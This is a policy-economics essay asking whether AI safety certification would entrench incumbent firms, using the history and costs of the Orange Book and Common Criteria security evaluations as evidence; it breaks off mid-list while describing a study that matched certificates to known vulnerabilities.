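# Do Certification Regimes for AI Safety Entrench Incumbents? Evidence from Security Certification

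## How certification works and how it could protect established firms

Certification is a formal statement, by a body other than the seller, that a product, process or firm meets a written standard. High-pressure steam boilers spread from about 1800 and some exploded, so insurers and others devised certification procedures, as Anderson and Fuloria recount in *Certification and Evaluation*. In 1894 William Merrill founded Underwriters' Laboratories, which first tested fire doors and extinguishers for insurers. The idea reached computer security in the 1980s, when the US Department of Defense published the criteria nicknamed the Orange Book. Governments have begun to require or reward outside checks on AI systems and the companies that build them.

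Critics of certification rules expect them to protect the firms that can already afford to comply. They worry about entrenchment, a lasting advantage that a rule gives incumbents (firms already established in a market) over smaller or newer rivals, beyond any advantage they get from having better products. A firm that wins customers because its product is safer is not entrenched in this sense, and neither is a firm whose head start disappears within a year.

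### Who does what in a scheme

A typical scheme has five parties. A government agency, international body or industry committee sets the requirements in a standard. The seller chooses a product, usually a specific version, and documents how it works. A testing laboratory, normally an accredited private company, examines the product against the standard and writes a report. A government reviewer reads the report, sends back questions and, once satisfied, issues the certificate. The buyer then looks the product up on a public list. The checking that leads up to the certificate is called conformity assessment.

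Schemes differ most in who tests the products and who pays for the testing. Under the Orange Book, engineers at a division of the National Security Agency tested products for the government that would use them. In the European scheme that followed, sellers paid government-licensed commercial laboratories to do the lower levels of testing. The Common Criteria, the international standard for evaluating the security of IT products since the late 1990s, kept that arrangement. In *Why Information Security is Hard*, the Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson called the arrangement a "pernicious innovation" because a seller who pays the laboratory can look for the most lenient one.

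How much a certificate matters depends on the buyer's rules. If buyers can ignore certificates, a seller can treat one as advertising and decide whether it is worth the money. The US government instead required Orange Book certification for computers that processed classified information at more than one level of secrecy. This created a market for certified systems in which sellers without a certificate could not compete. Any entrenchment is likely to be strongest where a rule excludes uncertified sellers in this way.

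### The economic case for certification

The usual economic argument starts with buyers who cannot judge quality before they pay. Anderson and Fuloria illustrate it with a town where 100 used cars are for sale. Fifty are reliable and worth $2,000 each, and the other fifty are "lemons" worth $1,000 each. Only the sellers know which is which. At the average price of $1,500, no owner of a good car will sell unless they have to. The good cars leave the market, the price falls towards $1,000, and almost all the cars still for sale are lemons.

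The argument comes from George Akerlof, whose original model is harsher. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, supposes that the quality of cars, x, is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at x and a buyer values it at 1.5x, so every car should be sold. But at any price p up to 2, only owners who value their cars at p or less will sell, so the average quality on offer is p/2. Buyers value the average car at 1.5 × p/2, or 0.75p, which is less than the price. At a price of 1, for instance, the cars on offer have an average quality of 0.5 and are worth 0.75 to buyers. A higher price brings better cars to market, but their average value to buyers remains below the price, so no trade takes place at any price. Akerlof puts the loss at half a unit of value per car. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001), which gave Akerlof a share of that year's economics prize, considered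 the article probably the most important single contribution to the economics of information.

Software security fits the model well because few customers can tell good encryption from bad. A trustworthy certificate would let them pay $2,000 for the good product and $1,000 for the bad one.

But the certificate, which economists treat as a signal of quality, works only if it costs a high-quality seller less than a low-quality one, according to Anderson and Fuloria. More precisely, if the certificate raises the price a seller can charge by B, good sellers will buy it and bad ones won't when it costs good sellers less than B and bad sellers more than B. In the used-car town, B is $1,000. If an inspection costs the owner of a good car $100 and the owner of a lemon $1,200, because the lemon needs repairs first, only the owner of the good car will buy the certificate. If the owner of the lemon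 can get through for $300, both will buy it, and buyers can't use it to tell the cars apart.

A flat fee causes a different problem because it sorts sellers by sales volume. Suppose a certificate costs every seller $200,000 and lets them charge $50 more per unit. A firm that sells 100,000 units earns an extra $5 million, so it applies. A firm that sells 1,000 units earns only an extra $50,000, so it does not apply, however good its product is. Customers may then wrongly conclude that the small firm's product is worse because it has no certificate.

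Certification can also help newcomers. Akerlof lists guarantees and brand names among the other institutions that deal with uncertain quality, and a new firm lacks a brand name. Anderson observes that managers often buy products they know to be second-rate from big-name suppliers, because that choice is the least likely to get them fired. An affordable certificate gives an unknown firm a way to compete with a famous name. But Akerlof also warned that institutions that vouch for quality tend to be few and large, so power can become concentrated around them. He gives the example of India's managing agencies, merchant houses whose reputation for honest dealing reassured investors. They earned monopoly profits from that reputation, and by one official survey they controlled 65.7 per cent of the net worth of the country's public limited companies. Theory alone therefore does not settle whether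 a given scheme will favour newcomers or established firms.

### Five routes to entrenchment

A certification rule could protect incumbents through its fixed cost, the delay it causes, the limited capacity of reviewers, incumbents' influence over the standard, and penalties for changing a certified product.

Fixed cost is the easiest to quantify. The figures below are illustrative and assume that a certificate costs $200,000 in fees, consultants and staff time, whatever the size of the seller.

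| | Small firm | Large firm |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $2 million | $2 billion |
| One certificate, as a share of revenue | 10% | 0.01% |
| Profit at a 10% margin | $200,000 | $200 million |
| One certificate, as a share of profit | 100% | 0.1% |
| Products that need a certificate | 1 | 100 |
| All certificates, as a share of revenue | 10% | 1% |

The small firm's burden is 1,000 times heavier for a single product, and still ten times heavier when the large firm has to certify its whole range. The small firm may also pay more than $200,000 for the same certificate. Large firms can employ compliance teams, while small ones must hire consultants or build the skills from scratch. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses this point to argue for taxing AI through the accounting procedures that firms already have.

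The small firm may still enter the market despite a heavy burden. If the certificate opens up $1 million a year of government sales at a gross margin of 50 per cent, it pays for itself in under five months. The firm stays out when it cannot raise the money in advance or doubts that the sales will come.

Delay can cost more than the certificate. A seller needed a government sponsor to enter the Orange Book process, and evaluation then often took two to three years, according to Anderson and Fuloria. A newcomer that spends $150,000 a month on salaries needs $3.6 million to cover a two-year wait, eighteen times the price of the certificate in the example. An incumbent can rely on income from an older, already certified product while it waits. Delay matters especially in software because, as Anderson points out, software gains value as more people use it and customers find it expensive to switch,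 so an early lead tends to last. But delay also hurt incumbents. Their certified products lagged well behind the commercial state of the art, which gave buyers who were free to choose a reason to buy other products.

Even when testing is quick, a product may have to wait for a reviewer. Suppose a government office can review 300 reports a year but receives 360. The backlog grows by 60 a year, so after five years a new report waits twelve months for review. A vendor with 40 products can file early and spread out its applications, but those filings also lengthen the wait for a newcomer with one product. Hiring more reviewers would fix the backlog, but careful testing would still take as long.

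Incumbents' influence over the standard has a less predictable effect. Anderson and Fuloria describe two American lock standards that required a lock to resist picking for a set time but did not test for "bumping", in which an intruder taps a cut-down key with a soft hammer. Most high-security locks on the market were easy to open covertly by such methods. The vendors had in effect written the standards around threats they could handle. This spared the vendors embarrassment and left customers worse off, but a new lockmaker could have passed the same easy test.

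To exclude rivals, a standard has to favour something that only the incumbents make. The standard for digital tachographs, which record how long lorry drivers have been at the wheel, came closer to doing this. In the late 1990s the British and German governments objected that French proposals, which would favour French suppliers, were insecure. The French side wrote a protection profile (a shared Common Criteria template of security requirements for one type of product) to suit its own industry, and had an English laboratory evaluate it. Rejecting the result would have cast doubt on Britain's own laboratories, and Britain accepted it.

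Rules about changes to a certified product matter because a certificate normally covers one version. A seller that finds a flaw must pay for another evaluation, ship a fixed version that nobody has certified, or leave the flaw in place until the next round. Anderson and Fuloria think the Common Criteria cope badly with products that need monthly patches, and they advise against using the criteria for industrial control systems. (ABB, which makes such systems and would have had to pay for certification, funded Fuloria's research.) A small firm whose main strength is rapid product improvement loses that strength under such a rule. An incumbent that changes its products slowly loses less, although one with many products has more certificates to renew.

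### The dispute over AI

Suspicion of AI rules grew partly because AI companies asked for them. On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee that the government should start by setting up a regulator to license AI work "above a certain scale of capabilities", with the power to revoke those licences, as Fox News reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*. He also wanted testing before release, according to DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony*. Nine days later Microsoft, OpenAI's close partner, published a blueprint, *Governing AI* (2023), which called for licences for highly capable models and for the data centres that train and run them, according to Fortune's *Microsoft president says the U.S. must create an A.I. regulatory agency* (2023). Licences grant permission, whereas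 certificates record a finding, but a licence that depends on passing outside tests raises the same worries about cost and delay.

Critics fear regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to dominate the body that is supposed to oversee it. George Stigler, who formalised the theory, wrote that "regulation is acquired by the industry", as quoted in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026). Thomas Metcalf's "AI Safety and Regulatory Capture", published in *AI & Society* in August 2025, applies the idea to AI. Its abstract, as reproduced by Longterm Wiki, defines capture as the use of regulation by powerful organisations to enrich themselves unjustly, and urges caution because AI safety has "enormous potential" for it. According to *Law Proofing the Future*, Metcalf's reasons are rapid innovation, regulators who know less than the industry, and resources concentrated in a few firms. The R Street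 Institute, a US think tank, uses a version of capture theory called "Bootleggers and Baptists", named after the Baptists who campaigned against Sunday alcohol sales on moral grounds and the bootleggers who profited from the ban. R Street casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists.

These arguments describe how vulnerable AI regulation is, without measuring how often anyone has exploited that vulnerability. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a count. It sorts capture into 27 mechanisms and finds 249 instances in 100 news articles. The most common categories were shaping the public story about AI and evading existing law. Companies and officials most often argued that regulation stifles innovation (16 per cent of articles) and that it is red tape (15 per cent). The taxonomy includes standard-setting by dominant firms under "market influence",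 but none of the ten most frequent mechanisms came from that category.

So the firms in these articles were mostly trying to weaken or escape rules, rather than using strict rules to keep rivals out. A weakened standard harms the public, but newcomers can meet it too. The evidence is also limited. The team chose 25 of the articles from a set about capture and drew the other 75 from Reuters. Two annotators working independently picked exactly the same mechanisms in only 21 articles before discussing their differences. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure the extent of capture. News reports would also tend to leave out what happens in technical committees, where a standard that favours incumbents would take shape.

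Defenders of regulation reply that a law can exempt small firms. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) explains that legislators often set thresholds to spare some firms burdensome compliance. SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and some US bills base the threshold on revenue instead. A $200,000 certificate would add 0.2 per cent to the cost of a $100 million training run. It would have to cost $10 million to be as large in proportion as it is for the $2 million firm in the table. For developers of that size, delay and a shortage of competent reviewers look like more serious risks than the price of a certificate.

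The EU's AI Act does more to help small firms comply than to exempt them. According to *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025), Article 62 gives them priority access to regulatory sandboxes (supervised settings for trying out a system), along with training and dedicated channels for questions. This should lower the cost of understanding the law more than the cost of testing.

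Exemptions can fail to protect small firms. A hospital or bank may still demand a certificate from a small supplier that the law exempts. Large firms can also use exemptions. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) describes how a company could keep commercial work under the AI Act's exemption for scientific research, patent the results so heavily that competitors stay away, and bring the product to market once it can easily afford to comply. The strategy is hypothetical, but it shows that an exemption meant to protect small firms has to be limited by size as well as by activity.

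### What would count as evidence

To test whether a certification rule entrenches established firms, we need to know which firms would have entered the market, and which would have stayed, without the rule. Holding many certificates does not by itself show entrenchment. If a vendor holds 300 of a scheme's 1,000 certificates and also makes 30 per cent of the sales where no certificate is required, the rule may have changed nothing.

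Economists measure concentration with market shares. A firm's market share is its sales divided by all sales in the market over the same period. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squares of all firms' shares, in percentage points. It approaches zero in a market of many tiny firms and reaches 10,000 in a monopoly. US antitrust agencies' 2023 merger guidelines treat a market with an HHI above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

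Five firms with market shares of 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 per cent give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 900 + 625 + 400 + 225 + 100 = 2,250. Suppose that after a certification rule takes effect, the two smallest firms leave and the other three divide their customers in proportion to size. The shares become 40, 33.3 and 26.7 per cent, and the index rises by about 1,170 points to 3,420. If the index in a similar market without the rule rose from 2,250 to 3,000 over the same years, only about 420 points of the increase could be attributed to the rule.

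Entrenchment can also leave the index unchanged. If the price of a certificate deterred a sixth firm that would have entered the original market and taken a tenth of every rival's sales, the index would stay at 2,250 instead of falling to about 1,920. The sales data would not show that a firm had been kept out.

Better evidence would track how many firms apply for the first time each year, how many start an evaluation and give up, and whether either number changes when a scheme cuts its fees or clears its queue. It would also compare product quality. If certified incumbents' products have fewer serious flaws than those of the firms that left, some of the incumbents' advantage comes from making better products.

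## From the Orange Book to Common Criteria: cost, delay and who took part

Security certification grew out of the US Defense Department's wish to let people with different security clearances safely share computers, which by the late 1960s could serve many users at once. A task force under Willis Ware studied the problem from 1967 to 1969, and its classified findings, known as the Ware Report, began to circulate in 1970. According to Lipner (2015), in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, its main conclusions were that the technology of the day could not protect secrets on a machine open to uncleared users, and that ordinary commercial operating systems would lack the necessary controls. Steven Lipner wrote one of the early military studies, commented on drafts of the Orange Book and later managed security at Microsoft, so he had dealt with both evaluators and vendors.

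The department first paid contractors to build secure systems, but the most ambitious project lost its funding in 1976. Steve Walker, a Pentagon official, then changed the strategy so that the government would publish criteria and judge products that companies already sold. Vendors disliked this less than a specification telling them how to build their systems. The department set up an evaluation centre inside the National Security Agency (NSA) in 1981 and published the Orange Book in August 1983.

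### Evaluation by government engineers

The Orange Book sorted systems into classes. Class C2 covered ordinary commercial security, such as audit records and controls over who could open each file. Class B1 added labels such as "Secret" and barred programs from copying labelled data to places that people with a lower clearance could read. Classes B2, B3 and A1 required increasingly thorough analysis of the design, up to formal proofs. The centre's staff expected vendors to start at C2 and move up to the higher classes.

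Vendors soon found the criteria harder to predict than they had hoped. A 1982 draft had named IBM's RACF, which controlled access to mainframe files, as a candidate for C2. IBM had long been involved with the programme and expected that rating, but in 1984 the evaluators gave RACF only C1, apparently because it did not guarantee that a new file would be free of data left over from deleted ones. ACF2, a competing product, passed at C2 at about the same time.

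Evaluators also asked for far more design documentation at C2 and B1 than vendors thought the Orange Book required. Vendors added staff or hired contractors to write documents that helped the evaluators but not the developers. Firms with unusual products had further trouble. One former vendor employee told Lipner about a system that ran its security software alone on a dedicated small computer. The evaluators made the firm build an extra tool to report access rights in a form they could follow. In the employee's view, the evaluators "made up" interpretations whenever a product did not work the way they thought it should.

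The centre completed few evaluations, with 35 from 1984 to 1993 and a total of 76 by the end of 1998, by Lipner's count. Sixty of the 76 were at C2 or B1. According to Richard Smith's *Trends in Government Endorsed Security Product Evaluations*, limits on the centre's staff would explain the low rate. Smith was an engineer at Secure Computing, a vendor that took products through several of these schemes. Evaluations also took two to three years and required a government sponsor, according to Anderson and Fuloria.

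The large incumbent computer makers abandoned the highest classes, while a specialist stayed. Digital Equipment cancelled a high-security evaluation in 1990 because it saw too small a market. IBM built a B2 version of Xenix, a Unix system for the PC, and then gave it to Trusted Information Systems, a consultancy that took it through two B2 evaluations. However, the consultancy's founder, Walker, had started the evaluation programme.

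The evaluation of Secure Computing's Standard Mail Guard, which passed email between classified and less classified networks, stalled for other reasons. Smith (2013) recalls in *TCSEC* that the team designed the guard for class A1 and expected the NSA to pay for the evaluation, since the project was the agency's own. When the time came, the agency was not ready to pay. It adopted the guard anyway, because it accepted the team's argument that the design was secure, and the evaluation never finished. The secure core on which the guard ran had taken 211,000 hours of labour, or about 105 years for one person. A newcomer without such a customer would have had to finance that work and then wait for the certificate before selling.

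The government created demand for C2 systems with a 1987 policy, under the slogan "C2 by '92", that required agencies handling national security information to use them. Most vendors responded by having their standard operating systems evaluated, and government buyers soon found it hard to get an unevaluated one. Completed evaluations at all classes rose to 17 in 1994. Lipner notes, however, that many vendors disappeared in the upheavals of the 1990s computer market despite having C2 products.

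### The move to commercial laboratories

The NSA's centre accepted only US vendors, so other governments set up their own schemes. Several European countries, and later Australia, used shared criteria called ITSEC. A vendor that wanted government customers in both the US and Europe often had to pay for two evaluations. Microsoft, for instance, took Windows NT version 3 through the Orange Book process in 1995 and through ITSEC in 1996.

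ITSEC differed from the Orange Book in two ways that mattered to small or unusual vendors. Commercial laboratories did the evaluations, so the number of government engineers no longer limited how many could be done. Vendors also wrote their own security target, a document listing the product's security features and the threats it addresses. An Orange Book rating required every feature on a fixed list, whether or not the product's buyers needed it. Under ITSEC, a firewall maker could have its product evaluated on the features relevant to a firewall.

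Participation grew quickly. Smith counted 242 evaluations on official US, British and Australian lists from 1984 to 1999. They averaged three a year in the 1980s, more than ten from 1990 to 1993, and 30 from 1994. ITSEC accounted for most of the growth, while Orange Book evaluations stayed at about five in a typical year. Laboratories were part of the reason, but the British government also enforced its rule that departments buy evaluated security products, whereas Smith thought the US government did not enforce its own.

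Laboratories also competed on price. In late 1999 US laboratories' first quotes for evaluations under the new Common Criteria were two to three times as high as British ones, and narrowing the gap took a lot of negotiation. Because governments had agreed to accept one another's certificates, a vendor could take its product wherever the work was cheapest or the examiners most lenient.

The Common Criteria grew out of efforts to merge the Orange Book with its foreign counterparts. The US, Canada, France, Germany and Britain agreed in 1998 to recognise one another's certificates, and the criteria became an international standard in 1999.

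### How a Common Criteria evaluation works

A vendor begins by writing a security target, which either describes the product in the vendor's own terms or adopts a ready-made protection profile. The vendor also picks an Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL) from 1 to 7, which sets how deeply the laboratory examines the product. The laboratory analyses the vendor's documents, tests the product against the target and writes a confidential report. A government body reviews the report, issues a certificate and publishes a short summary. In the US that body is the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which the NSA founded with the National Institute of Standards and Technology in 1997 and later ran alone.

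The target limits what a certificate covers. A firewall maker might claim that its product blocks traffic from unlisted addresses and records every administrator's login. The laboratory checks those two claims. If the product also contains a web server that the target leaves out, the certificate does not cover that server.

The table below shows what each level involves (GAO's *Information Assurance*, 2006) and how many of 186 products on a US list held each level in 2007 (Route Fifty's *Under attack*, 2007).

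| Level | What the evaluation involves | US products in 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Tests against a specification and a check of the user guidance | 5 |
| EAL2 | A look at the product's structure, for low to moderate assurance | 90 |
| EAL3 | Partial confirmation of the vendor's own tests, and evidence that the vendor looked for obvious flaws | 33 |
| EAL4 | Analysis of the design and an independent search for obvious flaws | 53 |
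| EAL5 | A partly formal design, resistant to moderately capable attackers | 3 |
| EAL6 | A verified, partly formal design, resistant to highly capable attackers | 0 |
| EAL7 | A formal design and full independent confirmation of the vendor's tests | 2 |

Nearly half of the products were certified at EAL2, and only five above EAL4. Other countries recognised certificates only up to EAL4, so a vendor that paid for a higher level gained little abroad.

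### What evaluation cost in the mid-2000s

*Information Assurance* remains the fullest outside study of the US scheme. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, conducted it from May 2005 to February 2006. GAO interviewed vendors, laboratories, industry groups and officials, and surveyed 24 large federal agencies, all of which replied. It chose vendors partly for their brand recognition and considered them leaders in their fields, although they varied in size. The study therefore describes the experience of firms inside the scheme much better than that of firms that stayed out.

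Vendors and laboratories negotiated the price, which varied with the assurance level, the number of features in the security target and the product's design. Laboratories gave GAO a range of costs and times for each level. Smith reads the chart as showing that EAL4 evaluations cost $150,000 to $350,000 and took 9 to 25 months. If prices have kept pace with US inflation, the cost would be roughly $240,000 to $570,000 today.

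Two trade-press articles give comparable figures. FCW's *GAO* (2006) quotes Daniel Kent, a Cisco manager responsible for federal sales engineering, who thought the process should take no more than six months. Jackson (2007), in *The Common Criteria*, cites an estimate from Smith's later work. The table lists these figures with the older estimates.

| Evaluation | Date of estimate | Cost | Duration | Source |
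|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange Book, class B1 | Mid-1990s | $2.5 million | Not given | Smith |
| ITSEC E3 or Common Criteria EAL4 | About 2000 | $1 million | Not given | Smith |
| Common Criteria EAL4 | 2006 | $150,000 to $350,000 | 9 to 25 months | GAO |
| Certification as Cisco experienced it | 2006 | Not given | 10 to 18 months | FCW |
| Typical Common Criteria evaluation | 2007 | $250,000 | 2 years | Jackson |

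The fall in cost is smaller than it looks. The $2.5 million figure is one vendor's informal estimate, and the $1 million figure was a rule of thumb. Either may include the vendor's own staff time, whereas GAO's figures came from laboratories. In 2007, Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, spoke of evaluations costing "millions of dollars". Paller thought $10,000 and a few weeks would be reasonable.

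Laboratories also counted time from the signing of the contract to the end of testing, while vendors counted from the day they decided to seek a certificate to the day they received it. The vendors' count therefore included choosing a laboratory and writing documents. Laboratory officials said the documents took vendors about six months on average, before testing could begin. If a vendor finished its documents before signing, an EAL4 evaluation would take 15 to 31 months in all. A newcomer spending $150,000 a month on salaries, as in the earlier example, would spend $2.25 million to $4.65 million in that time, many times the laboratory's bill. It would need to earn that money from customers who did not insist on a certificate.

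The six months of paperwork was hardest on first-time applicants. GAO found that vendors new to the process did not know how much documentation it required and underestimated how long it would take. A vendor that kept its documents up to date could complete its next evaluation faster and more cheaply. The US scheme also let a vendor with a certified product submit only the changes in a new version, if it joined a maintenance programme. Both helped firms that already held certificates, though neither was designed to keep others out.

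### The queue, and the products agencies could not find

NIAP needed skilled reviewers, called validators, to check the laboratories' work. In fiscal year 2005 it lost about ten of them, four government employees and six contractors. Many validators were close to retirement, the job did not appeal to recent graduates, and a new recruit took 12 to 24 months to become proficient.

Demand meanwhile rose because, from July 2002, a federal policy required evaluated products for national security systems, which handle classified or intelligence information. The number of products in evaluation grew from about 20 in fiscal year 2002 to 142 in February 2006, and five to seven more arrived each month. Over roughly the same period, the list of certified products grew from about 20 to 127, or a little over two a month. GAO warned that a backlog could develop.

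The figures for the next six months were better. In August 2006 the US scheme had 140 products in evaluation and had issued 154 certificates, according to a presentation on the Common Criteria portal. If the two sets of figures are comparable, NIAP was completing more than four products a month and the queue had stopped growing. NIAP wanted Congress to let it charge vendors for reviews so that it could hire more staff. That would have shortened the wait but raised the price, which would have helped newcomers that were using up their savings while they waited but hurt small firms with little to spend.

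Individual evaluations could still be slow. The scheme's January 2009 list, *Products and Protection Profiles in Evaluation*, gives several dates for each product. If the earliest is the start and the latest is the expected finish, an access-control product from CA would take 12 months at EAL3. At EAL4, Cimcor's file-monitoring software would take 21 months and Check Point's disk encryption 29. Check Point was a well-known security company, so an established name did not guarantee a quick evaluation.

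The delay also affected government buyers. Of the 24 agencies in GAO's survey, 18 had bought evaluated products, and 15 of those reported benefits, most often help with purchasing decisions. But ten of the 18 said that the listed products were not the current versions, and seven said that products they needed were not listed. GAO did not verify the agencies' reports.

The survey suggests that the purchasing rule gave certified vendors limited protection. An agency that needed a firewall for a classified network had fewer sellers to choose from than a private company, and might have to accept an older version. But the policy let agencies put off compliance case by case when certified products did not meet their needs or lacked current technology. It also did not bind the rest of government, though ten agencies had chosen to buy evaluated products for less sensitive systems.

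### From assurance levels to protection profiles

By 2005 some national schemes doubted that Common Criteria evaluations were effective. Lipner says that member governments eventually saw no benefit in detailed examinations that required extensive design documents. They decided to specify security features narrowly, along with the tests for checking them. In early 2014 NIAP announced that broad evaluation of an operating system, the original purpose of the Orange Book, did not improve security enough to justify its cost.

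The protection profile replaced the assurance level as the centre of the US scheme. In 2006 a profile was optional and a vendor could choose its own claims. Today a vendor picks one of nine laboratories to test its product against one or more profiles that NIAP has approved, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *The National Information Assurance Partnership's Evaluation and Certification Process* (2025). The vendor and laboratory still decide together which profiles to use and which features to test.

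NIAP combined the profiles with time limits. Its rules normally allow six months for an evaluation and keep a product on the list for two years. In one recent case described in the inspector general's report, a laboratory searched for known flaws in two remote-access products in early October 2023 and finished its reports in mid-December. NIAP certified the products on 23 February 2024, after some retesting to deal with newly disclosed flaws. This took about four and a half months, compared with the 9 to 25 months that laboratories reported for EAL4 in 2006, but it excludes any preparation before the search.

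For a small vendor the reform removed one obstacle and added two. Narrow, prescribed tests call for less design documentation, which had been the main burden on first-time applicants. But a two-year listing turns a one-off expense into a recurring one. If each round cost $200,000, the vendor would pay $100,000 a year for as long as it wanted to sell to national security customers. A vendor with a new kind of product may also find that no suitable profile exists, and then has to wait for somebody to write one. In August 2006 the US government had 38 validated profiles, with six under evaluation and four in development. The security target had freed vendors from the Orange Book's fixed list of features, but mandatory profiles brought back fixed lists, one for each type of product.

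Established vendors have more opportunity to influence those profiles, because a start-up would struggle to spare an engineer for the committee work. Even so, established vendors have not always felt influential. Vendors formed a forum to work with NIAP and its foreign counterparts, but Wesley Higaki, who directed product certification at Symantec, complained in Route Fifty that the forum's results had been disappointing and that vendors lacked a formal say. Don Wright of Lexmark, however, described a good working relationship with NIAP officials on the profile for printers.

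Laboratories disliked parts of the reform. atsec, one of the US scheme's laboratories, argued in *Programming the Evaluation Robot* (2012) that an evaluation reduced to a checklist has no value. atsec had a commercial interest in this criticism, since laboratories sell the hours that a shorter evaluation saves. But a year later, in *Vendor Viewpoints (from a Lab)* (2013), it also reported that its customers were frustrated. They wanted quicker evaluations and "a stable, common worldwide evaluation standard". Instead, the entry requirements differed by product, by country and by the policy in force at the time. Some products needed a separate certificate for their encryption under FIPS 140 before they could start. A large vendor can assign staff to follow such rules, while a small one usually has to pay a consultant.

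### Recognition across borders and the EU's scheme

The agreement among governments to accept one another's certificates helps small vendors more than any discount, because a single evaluation lets them sell in many countries. By February 2006 the agreement had 22 members, and all 22 accepted certificates at up to EAL4 from any of the nine members that issued them. If an evaluation costs $250,000 and five countries each require their own, a vendor pays up to $1.25 million to sell in all five, compared with $250,000 under mutual recognition.

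According to atsec in 2012, some governments had concluded that they could no longer rely on other members' certificates at the levels they had previously accepted. A revised agreement in September 2014 limited recognition to evaluations against collaborative protection profiles, which governments, vendors and laboratories write together, and to other evaluations up to EAL2. Of the 186 products on the 2007 US list, 86 were certified at EAL3 or EAL4, the levels that lost full recognition. Several European governments kept a separate agreement that recognised higher levels among themselves.

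The European Union has since replaced those national arrangements with its own scheme, the EUCC, which the European Commission adopted in January 2024 and which took effect in February 2025. It uses the Common Criteria and has two levels, "substantial" and "high". Accredited private bodies can issue "substantial" certificates, while national authorities control "high" ones. A certificate is valid throughout the EU for up to five years, and the scheme is voluntary unless another law makes it compulsory. A vendor may still write its own security target.

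The EU and the US differ on that last point. NIAP requires approved profiles, so it does not accept an EUCC certificate for a product evaluated against its maker's own security target. A vendor that wants to sell in both markets can choose a profile that both sides accept, if one exists for its product, or pay for two evaluations, as Microsoft did in the 1990s. The agreement is still growing and had 35 member countries in July 2025, but the set of certificates that every member must accept has narrowed.

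### Who took part

Repeat customers were common in these schemes from early on. By Smith's count, an average of 38 per cent of the evaluations completed each year from 1987 to 1999 were repeats. Some covered a new version of a product that already had a certificate. Digital Equipment, for example, had three versions of its SEVMS operating system evaluated between 1994 and 1996. Others covered the same product under a second country's criteria. A repeat usually cost less than a first evaluation, and even less if the same laboratory did both.

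Smith later grouped all evaluations up to 2005 by vendor, allowing for mergers where possible. A large group of vendors had completed one evaluation and not returned, while the rest had completed two or more. Smith's explanation is that some companies build an internal organisation for certification, teach their marketing staff to promote it and include the expense in their prices, while others try it once and decide that it costs too much for what it brings. Many firms could evidently enter the scheme, but staying in favoured those with enough sales or products to spread the cost, as would be expected with a fixed cost.

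Certified products nevertheless made up a small part of the market. Using reviews in security magazines from 2003 and 2004, Smith estimated that 3 to 6 per cent of security products had been evaluated. Among firewalls, one of the most frequently evaluated types, the share was closer to 20 per cent. Magazines review products that interest a general business audience, so the method misses specialised ones, and Smith doubted that anyone could count security products properly. Even so, most firewall makers were selling without a certificate. The rule restricted what the government could buy but left the much larger private market open, which is probably the main reason Common Criteria certification did not decide which security companies survived.

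The number of certificates kept rising after the move to commercial laboratories. Evaluations worldwide ran at 200 to 300 a year from 2007 to 2013, compared with three a year in the 1980s. These totals do not show whether more firms took part. Smith's figure of 38 per cent for repeats gives a rough baseline for the years before the Common Criteria took over.

The number of US laboratories has hardly changed since 2006. GAO counted ten in February 2006. The portal's presentation listed nine that August, with more firms seeking approval, and the inspector general counted nine in 2025. The 2006 list included large government contractors, such as Booz Allen Hamilton and Computer Sciences Corporation, and specialists such as atsec and InfoGard. Nine laboratories of equal size would give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 1,110. The index would pass 1,800, the threshold for a highly concentrated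 market, if one laboratory did about 36 per cent of the work and the other eight shared the rest equally. Vendors would then still have nine laboratories to choose from, but a delay or price rise at the largest would affect more than a third of vendors.

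## Whether Common Criteria products were more secure

Purchasing rules gave certified vendors some protection from competition in the national security market. If certified products were also more secure, the vendors had earned part of that advantage. The evidence is the flaws that evaluators found before a product passed and those that others found afterwards.

### What evaluators found

Officials at NIAP, the body that runs the US scheme, told GAO that evaluators found software flaws in nearly every product and that an evaluation led to two or three fixes on average. Four vendors said evaluation had exposed flaws in their products or documentation. One laboratory had found documentation errors in all 90 products it had evaluated. Six of the seven vendors GAO visited said evaluation had improved how they developed software, which could benefit products they never submitted.

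Most of these fixes were probably minor. In 2004 Jean Schaffer, NIAP's director, said that testing had removed exploitable flaws from 30 per cent of products and added or extended security features in about 40 per cent, according to Shostack + Friends Blog's *Common Criteria*. Adam Shostack, the blog's author, thought this was poor value. At the lowest price Schaffer quoted, $100,000 for an EAL2 evaluation, vendors would pay a total of about $330,000 for each product that had an exploitable flaw removed. Shostack noted that $100,000 would also buy three to six months of security review by an expert.

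Every product evaluated up to then had passed. Shostack attributed this to vendors being able to keep trying in private until their products passed, while the scheme published only the final report. According to GAO, a vendor could also remove a flawed feature from the evaluation and fix only the flaws in what remained. For example, a firewall maker with a faulty remote-login page could drop the page from its security target and still ship it to customers. The average of two or three fixes therefore leaves out flaws in features that vendors removed from the evaluation.

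Outsiders could not check these figures because laboratories had signed nondisclosure agreements with vendors and NIAP had not collected the laboratories' records of flaws and fixes. GAO recommended publishing summary counts, which would not have to reveal any vendor's secrets. The Defense Department agreed and admitted that most of its figures for 2004 and 2005 came from informal queries to the laboratories. It said it had started collecting monthly data on each evaluation and was designing a final report that would list every change to the product.

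### Matching certificates to known vulnerabilities

Researchers without access to laboratory records can still count the flaws that became public. In the largest such study, *sec-certs* (2023), Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic collected the records of 5,356 certificates, of which 1,631 were active and 3,725 archived. They searched for each product in the US National Vulnerability Database, which is built around CVEs, the entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities.

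The difficulty lies in the names. A certificate has a free-form title, while the database identifies affected products through platform records, which have separate fields for vendor, product and version. The team's program worked as follows:

1. It read the vendor, product name and version from each certificate's entry on the Common Criteria portal.
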